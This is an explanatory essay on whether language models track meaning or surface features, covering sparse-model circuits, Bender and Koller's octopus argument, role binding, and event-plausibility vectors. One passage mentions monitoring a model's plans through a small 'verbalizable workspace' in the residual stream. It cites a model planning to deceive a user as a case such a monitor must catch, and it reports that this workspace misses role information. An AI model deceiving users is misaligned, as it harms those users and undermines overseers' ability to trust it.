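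The OpenAI researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it while the rest of the model was held at its average activations. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model with the same loss on its training text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* also reports that individual weights are much more often interpretable in sparse models than in dense ones.

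One circuit determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. A neuron in the first MLP detects either kind of opening mark, and a second neuron's output is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The circuit has nine connections. Both neurons should respond to characters, as they do, because the correct closing mark depends on the character that opened the string.

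Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes it easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still lists both the compute and the scale as unsolved problems.

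They therefore also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned "bridges" that convert each model's activations into the other's. In one test, the dense model was given a string that opened with a double quotation mark. The researchers changed the sparse model's representation of the mark to "single" and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model's activations. The dense model then became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. The models had only four layers, so it is too early to say whether bridges could reveal shortcuts in a large model.

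A readable model can still learn a shortcut, as another of the circuits shows. The task is to close a Python list with one bracket if it is flat and two if it is nested. The model detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far. A later head predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. The model therefore uses the density of brackets, a surface feature, in place of the list's structure.

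For example, using made-up numbers, a 20-token nested list with two opening brackets has an average of 0.1 and a 20-token flat list with one has 0.05, so a threshold of 0.075 separates them. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average also falls to 0.05 and the model closes it with one bracket. Gao and colleagues found this failure on long lists. As they predicted, the model also made the opposite error, closing a flat list with two brackets when they put unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it.

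Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, so the shortcut was not unique to sparse models. The sparse architecture helped the researchers find the shortcut, but the models were still trained to predict the next token, which rewards relying on bracket density whenever that gives the right token. Limiting the number of connections might even encourage crude rules like this one, since they usually need fewer connections.

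To discourage this shortcut, a developer could add training examples for which bracket density gives the wrong answer: long nested lists and comments with stray brackets. The developer would be using the circuit to choose which examples to add, which is a more direct use of evidence from inside a model than in any of the data experiments described above.

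## What surface-sensitive neurons show about meaning

The common view that language models learn correlations in text and not what the text means combines two claims. The first is that no system can learn meaning from text alone, however well it predicts. The second is that present models produce their answers from surface features. The bracket circuit seems to support this view, and someone could also cite token detectors and layout neurons. However, neurons can provide evidence about the second claim but hardly any about the first.

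### The argument that text is not enough

The best-known argument for the first claim comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as a relation between forms and something outside language. They write this relation as a set of pairs,

$$M \subseteq E \times I,$$

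where $E$ contains expressions and $I$ contains the communicative intents that people use them to evoke. To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it. A listener does this by combining the expression's conventional meaning with knowledge of the situation and guesses about what the speaker wants. A model trained only to predict strings sees the first half of each pair and never the second, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn the relation.

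Bender and Koller's standard for understanding is stricter than contextual meaning, which requires only that a model's answers follow the content of a passage. A model could meet the weaker standard on every test and still not understand anything in their sense.

Their main illustration is a thought experiment in which two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the second person's replies, and then cuts the cable and answers in that person's place. The octopus handles small talk well, because a reply only has to fit the conversation. When the first person describes a catapult for coconuts, it can answer "Cool idea, great job!", as the second person often did after similar messages. But it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it couldn't build the catapult. When a bear attacks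 the first person and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer.

Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 the bear question, and it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models can give sensible advice, which counts against the prediction that a system trained on form would fail here. However, the octopus overheard only two people, while a language model was trained on much of what people have written about bears and sticks. A defender of the argument could say that the model is passing on advice from people who knew what the words referred to, and that it would fail in a more unusual emergency.

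The argument also applies only to models trained solely to predict strings. Developers train most current assistants further on human ratings of their answers, and often on images or the results of running code. Each of these provides some connection to things outside the text, although how much is debatable.

In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors gave the sceptical view its popular name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They described a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data, based on how such sequences tend to combine and without reference to meaning. This goes further than the octopus argument, because it describes how a model produces text. A model that worked out who did what to whom, and used the result to answer, would not fit the description, even if it didn't know what the words referred to. Evidence from inside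 models is therefore relevant to the parrot description in a way that it isn't to the octopus argument.

### What assertions reveal

Text may contain more information about meaning than the octopus argument implies. Programmers, for example, often write tests such as "assert 2 + 3 == 5". If programmers assert only true things, this line shows that "2 + 3" and "5" have the same value, though not what five is. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and Schwartz, 2021) examines how much a system could learn from such assertions. The system only had to emulate meaning, by finding representations that preserve relations such as equivalence, and did not have to connect words to objects.

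Whether a learner can emulate meaning from assertions alone depends on the language. In a strongly transparent language, such as simple arithmetic, every expression has the same value wherever it appears. Merrill and colleagues proved that assertions are enough to emulate meaning in such a language. For instance, a learner could represent each expression by the shortest one known to equal it, so that "2 + 3" and "10 / 2" both become "5". But when an expression's value can depend on context, as with "she" or "the pitch" in English, emulation can be uncomputable, which means that no procedure gets every case right.

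*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) tested the positive result on real networks. Models trained only on expressions from a strongly transparent logical language could consistently evaluate the expressions and compare their values. The paper also reports a difficulty with natural language that parallels the theoretical problem with context.

These results count against the strongest version of the first claim, since a system can learn some semantic relations from text alone. They support a weaker version, that text does not fully determine meaning when meaning varies with context. Uncomputability means that no model can get every case right, but we can infer little from it about how often a model will succeed on ordinary sentences. The theory also makes learning from text easier than it is in practice, because real text contains lies, jokes and fiction, which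 make its assertions less dependable than a programmer's tests.

### Binding words to roles

Much behavioural evidence supports the second claim, which is about present models. Bender and Koller cite BERT's failures on HANS and a test of argument comprehension on which BERT's accuracy fell to chance after researchers added examples that negated part of the originals. More recent work shows that fine-tuned models lose accuracy when a fact appears in another domain's sentence pattern. Such failures show that models sometimes rely on form to answer. Researchers have to examine the models' internal representations to find out whether they also represent content.

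In an early example from a 2023 paper, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes could read the state of the board from the model's activations, and editing that state changed which moves the model predicted. So learning to predict sequences can lead a network to track the situation that the sequences describe. But Othello has fixed rules and a board of only 64 squares, and most text describes situations that are much less orderly.

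In language, a basic test of content is whether a model keeps track of who did what to whom. If a model represented a sentence by adding up one vector per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would be identical. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that networks avoid this by combining a vector $f_i$ for each word with a vector $r_i$ for its role, such as subject or object. The whole sentence is then

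$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b.$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means that every entry of one vector multiplies every entry of the other, which gives a table of numbers. $W$ and $b$ turn the summed table into an ordinary vector. For example, let "cats" and "subject" both be $(1, 0)$, and let "dogs" and "object" both be $(0, 1)$. Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become

$$\text{cats chase dogs: } \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{dogs chase cats: } \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

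The words are the same, but the representations differ.

To test the proposal, McCoy and colleagues trained a separate model with exactly this structure to imitate the activations of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. They then replaced GPT-OSS's vectors for the input with the imitations at every layer. With roles suited to each task, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original.

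Next they edited single words. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" as a description of the object and added the vector for "polite" as a description of the subject. GPT-OSS then usually behaved as if the input were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Moving an adjective succeeded 98% of the time, and moving a prepositional phrase succeeded 89% of the time. The average success rate over 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%.

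Some of the edits concerned computer code, the subject of another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments. They imagined a model trained on Java programs without a compiler or sample outputs, and defined a program's meaning as the function from its inputs to its outputs. GPT-OSS predicted the output of short Python programs with over 96% accuracy. When the researchers edited its representation of which variable a function was applied to, its prediction changed accordingly in 96% of cases. By Bender and Koller's definition, the model has captured some of these programs' meaning. But its training text presumably included many programs together with their outputs, so this does not test whether code alone would have been enough to learn this.

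The grammatical tasks are weaker evidence about meaning, because a model could turn an active sentence into a passive one by rearranging its form, without knowing what an economist is. The study does show that GPT-OSS represents more than which words are present, and that its answers depend on this extra structure.

Some of that structure may itself be a surface feature. McCoy and colleagues also examined the vector at the full stop after a sentence in seven language models. For complex sentences, assigning each word a role based on its position, counted from both ends of the sentence, reproduced this vector much better than assigning grammatical roles did, so the vector mainly recorded word order. In GPT-OSS's grammatical tasks, however, edits that followed the sentence's structure succeeded, while edits that followed only word order mostly failed. A model can evidently represent word order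 in one place and use structure in another.

A network could also have memorised "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as two unrelated items. To check, the researchers tested the imitating model on combinations of word and role that they had hidden from it. If the network stored each combination separately, the imitating model could only guess how to place three unseen words in three slots, and would be right one time in six. The imitating models did better than this for nearly all the networks, and on every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic. But GPT-OSS itself may have seen all of these combinations in training. The experiment therefore shows that it represents familiar combinations systematically, but leaves open whether it could handle a word in a role it had never encountered, which earlier networks often failed to do.

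Whether researchers find roles also depends on where in the model they look. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, studied the "verbalizable workspace", a small part of the residual stream that researchers can translate into words. Some hope to use it to monitor a model's plans. A monitor would need to distinguish a model that plans to deceive a user from a user who plans to deceive a model, although both involve the same concepts.

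In three open models, a linear probe could read roles almost perfectly from the full residual stream. A probe limited to the workspace did worse than one given a random subspace of the same size. Removing the workspace's ten most active directions specifically impaired the handling of roles in only one of the three models. Someone who examined only the workspace might conclude that these models represent an unordered set of concepts, even though role information was elsewhere in the same activations.

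### Telling the impossible from the improbable

A model's handling of grammatical roles is little evidence of whether it knows anything about the world that sentences describe. One possible test is whether it gives impossible events a lower probability than merely odd ones. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, found that under some conditions all the models tested did worse than chance. For example, they gave a higher probability to a car getting a parking ticket from "the brake" than from "the explorer", probably because of a surface association: "brake" often appears near "car".

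Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for the distinction inside models instead. They used sentences about events that are probable (cooling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) or inconceivable (with yesterday). For each pair of categories, they took matched sentences and averaged the difference between the activations at the final full stop:

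$$\bar v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_i^{+} - r_i^{-}\big),$$

where $r_i^{+}$ comes from a sentence in the first category and $r_i^{-}$ from its partner in the second. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence's activations had the larger dot product with $\bar v$.

The vectors came from one dataset but also worked on three others, which included sentence pairs designed to defeat surface cues. Some pairs contained the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". In others, the inconceivable sentence contained the word more closely associated with the rest of the sentence, such as "microscope" instead of "traveller" in a sentence about funding scientific research. The vectors handled both kinds reliably, while sentence probabilities were systematically misleading for the second. Brown University's *Do AI language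 models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026), an announcement of the study, reports roughly 85% accuracy on the hardest distinctions, such as improbable versus impossible.

The vectors also reflected people's doubts about whether events were possible. For each event, the table shows the share of people who judged it possible and the prediction from Gemma-2-9B's vectors. Each prediction comes from a simple regression fitted to people's judgements of other events.

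| Event | People | Predicted from the vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| Cleaning a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| Staying awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Staying awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Grammar alone can hardly show that "cleaning a cloud" is impossible, so this is better evidence of content than the role experiments provide. But a model can encode a distinction without relying on it, just as a neuron can detect a reference number without affecting a loan decision. Lepori and colleagues offer only preliminary evidence that models use these vectors. They added the vectors to the activations of two small models during sentence completion. The unmodified model assigned the resulting completions lower probabilities, in the expected order from improbable to inconceivable. For "Someone fed the child with a",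 adding the vector for impossibility produced "video game" and "snake". They reported no comparison with random vectors of the same size, which might also have made the completions less probable.

Lepori and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Michaelov and colleagues. A model can represent an event as impossible and still give a sentence describing it a high probability, because probability also reflects word frequency and association. Together, the results are mixed evidence for the view that models learn only correlations, since models represent information about content but their predictions do not always reflect it.

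### Sentences with the same words

A study of human brains appears to have found the opposite about roles. For *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations of sentence meaning*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) scanned 30 people as they read 108 sentences. The sentences came in six sets that reused the same words. One set included "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment".

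The researchers calculated how similar each pair of sentences was in the brain data and in several computational models, then correlated the two sets of similarities. Over all 5,778 pairs, every main type of model did reasonably well, because most pairs share few words and any model can tell them apart. For the 918 pairs within sets, which were harder, the correlations in the brain's language areas were −0.204 for a model that averages word vectors, −0.045 for transformers on average, and 0.070 for a hybrid model with a separate vector for each role. The transformers' similarity scores were too high for sentences with swapped roles.

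These correlations are small. The researchers also asked 502 people to rate how similar the sentences were in meaning, and on the harder pairs these ratings had almost no correlation with the brain data. If the brain data do not match people's judgments of meaning, a transformer's failure to match the brain data is weak evidence that it misses the sentences' meaning.

The ratings themselves are a clearer standard. On the harder pairs, the transformers' vectors correlated with them at 0.661, compared with 0.437 for averaged word vectors and 0.683 for the hybrid model. But when the researchers asked GPT-4 to rate the pairs directly, its answers correlated at 0.838, higher than any other method. The hybrid model also relied on GPT-4 to label each word's role, so its success partly depended on a transformer's ability to identify who did what. Fodor and colleagues therefore stress that their results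 do not show that transformers fail to represent roles.

A small calculation shows how a model can represent roles perfectly and still make swapped sentences look alike. Suppose a model represents two sentences as $(3, 3, 1)$ and $(3, 3, -1)$. The first two numbers record which people the sentence mentions, and the third records which of them acted. The cosine similarity of the vectors is

$$\frac{9 + 9 - 1}{9 + 9 + 1} = \frac{17}{19} \approx 0.89,$$

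so the sentences seem nearly the same. Yet a later layer that reads only the third number can always tell them apart. Overall similarity shows what takes up most of a vector, which may not be what the model uses to answer a question. For this reason, the brain study and the role-binding study are compatible.

### From neurons to meaning

An observation favours one view over another only if it is more likely when that view is true. In terms of odds,

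$$\frac{P(\text{surface} \mid \text{observation})}{P(\text{content} \mid \text{observation})} = \frac{P(\text{surface})}{P(\text{content})} \times \frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{surface})}{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{content})}.$$

Here "surface" is the view that a model's answers on some task come from surface features, and "content" is the view that they come from what the passage says. A neuron in an early layer that detects the word "weather" is about equally likely on both views, because any system has to identify the words before it can use what they say. The last fraction is therefore close to 1, and the odds hardly change even if we find a thousand such neurons.

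Finding a circuit that tracks content has a similar limitation. Llama 3.1 8B has neurons that connect Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin, but it may use a shortcut for another question, or use the circuit and a shortcut together. Researchers who study shortcuts often accept this. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built HANS to expose shortcuts and later contributed to the evidence that models track content, McCoy and Linzen through work on role binding and Pavlick through work on event plausibility.

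A list of neurons with clear labels also gives a biased picture, because surface features are easier to find. An investigator can test for a token detector automatically, but few neurons have a simple label that describes content. McCoy and colleagues changed every number in a vector when they moved "polite" from one noun to another. They warn that studying individual neurons won't reveal much if a network stores information in directions that don't line up with single neurons. Someone searching GPT-OSS one neuron at a time might find many word detectors but none for "polite, describing the subject", even though the model uses that information.

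More useful evidence comes from inputs on which the two views make different predictions. Suppose a model reads one of these sentences and then has to say who helped:

| Sentence | First person mentioned | Who helped |
|---|---|---|
| The spy helped the poet. | spy | spy |
| The poet was helped by the spy. | poet | spy |
| The poet helped the spy. | poet | poet |

An investigator could run the model on the first sentence but replace the activations of a group of neurons with their activations from one of the other sentences. If copying from the second sentence moves the answer towards "poet", the neurons carry the order of the names, and the model is relying on it. If the answer moves that way only when copying from the third sentence, they carry something closer to who helped. The neurons should come from layers before the answer is determined, because later neurons may carry only the word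 the model is about to output.

The content view would have more support if the same neurons worked for new verbs, new sentence patterns and other languages. It is also supported when removing a shortcut reveals a better rule, as deleting the gender features did in the classifier of professors and nurses. The surface view would be supported if accuracy on such examples stayed poor after a repair, or if a probe could read the content but changing that content never affected the answer. These results would apply to one model and one kind of question, and none would settle Bender and Koller's claim, which is about how words connect to things outside the model.

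It is also unclear how far these findings apply to the strongest current models. Most of the neuron-level studies used GPT-2, OPT, Pythia or open models with about 8 billion parameters. The work on event plausibility used models with up to 13 billion, and the edits to word roles included one with about 20 billion. Developers of the most capable models usually keep the weights private, so outsiders can test the models' answers but can't examine their neurons. There are exceptions, such as Anthropic's study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

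A model's size affects which features a search can find. Lepori and colleagues report that the vectors separating possible from impossible events generalised much worse in models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Pythia 70M, in which researchers found the German neuron and the neuron for "prime factors", is almost 30 times smaller than a 2-billion-parameter model. If a search of such a small model finds mostly surface features, that may be because the model is too small to represent much else.
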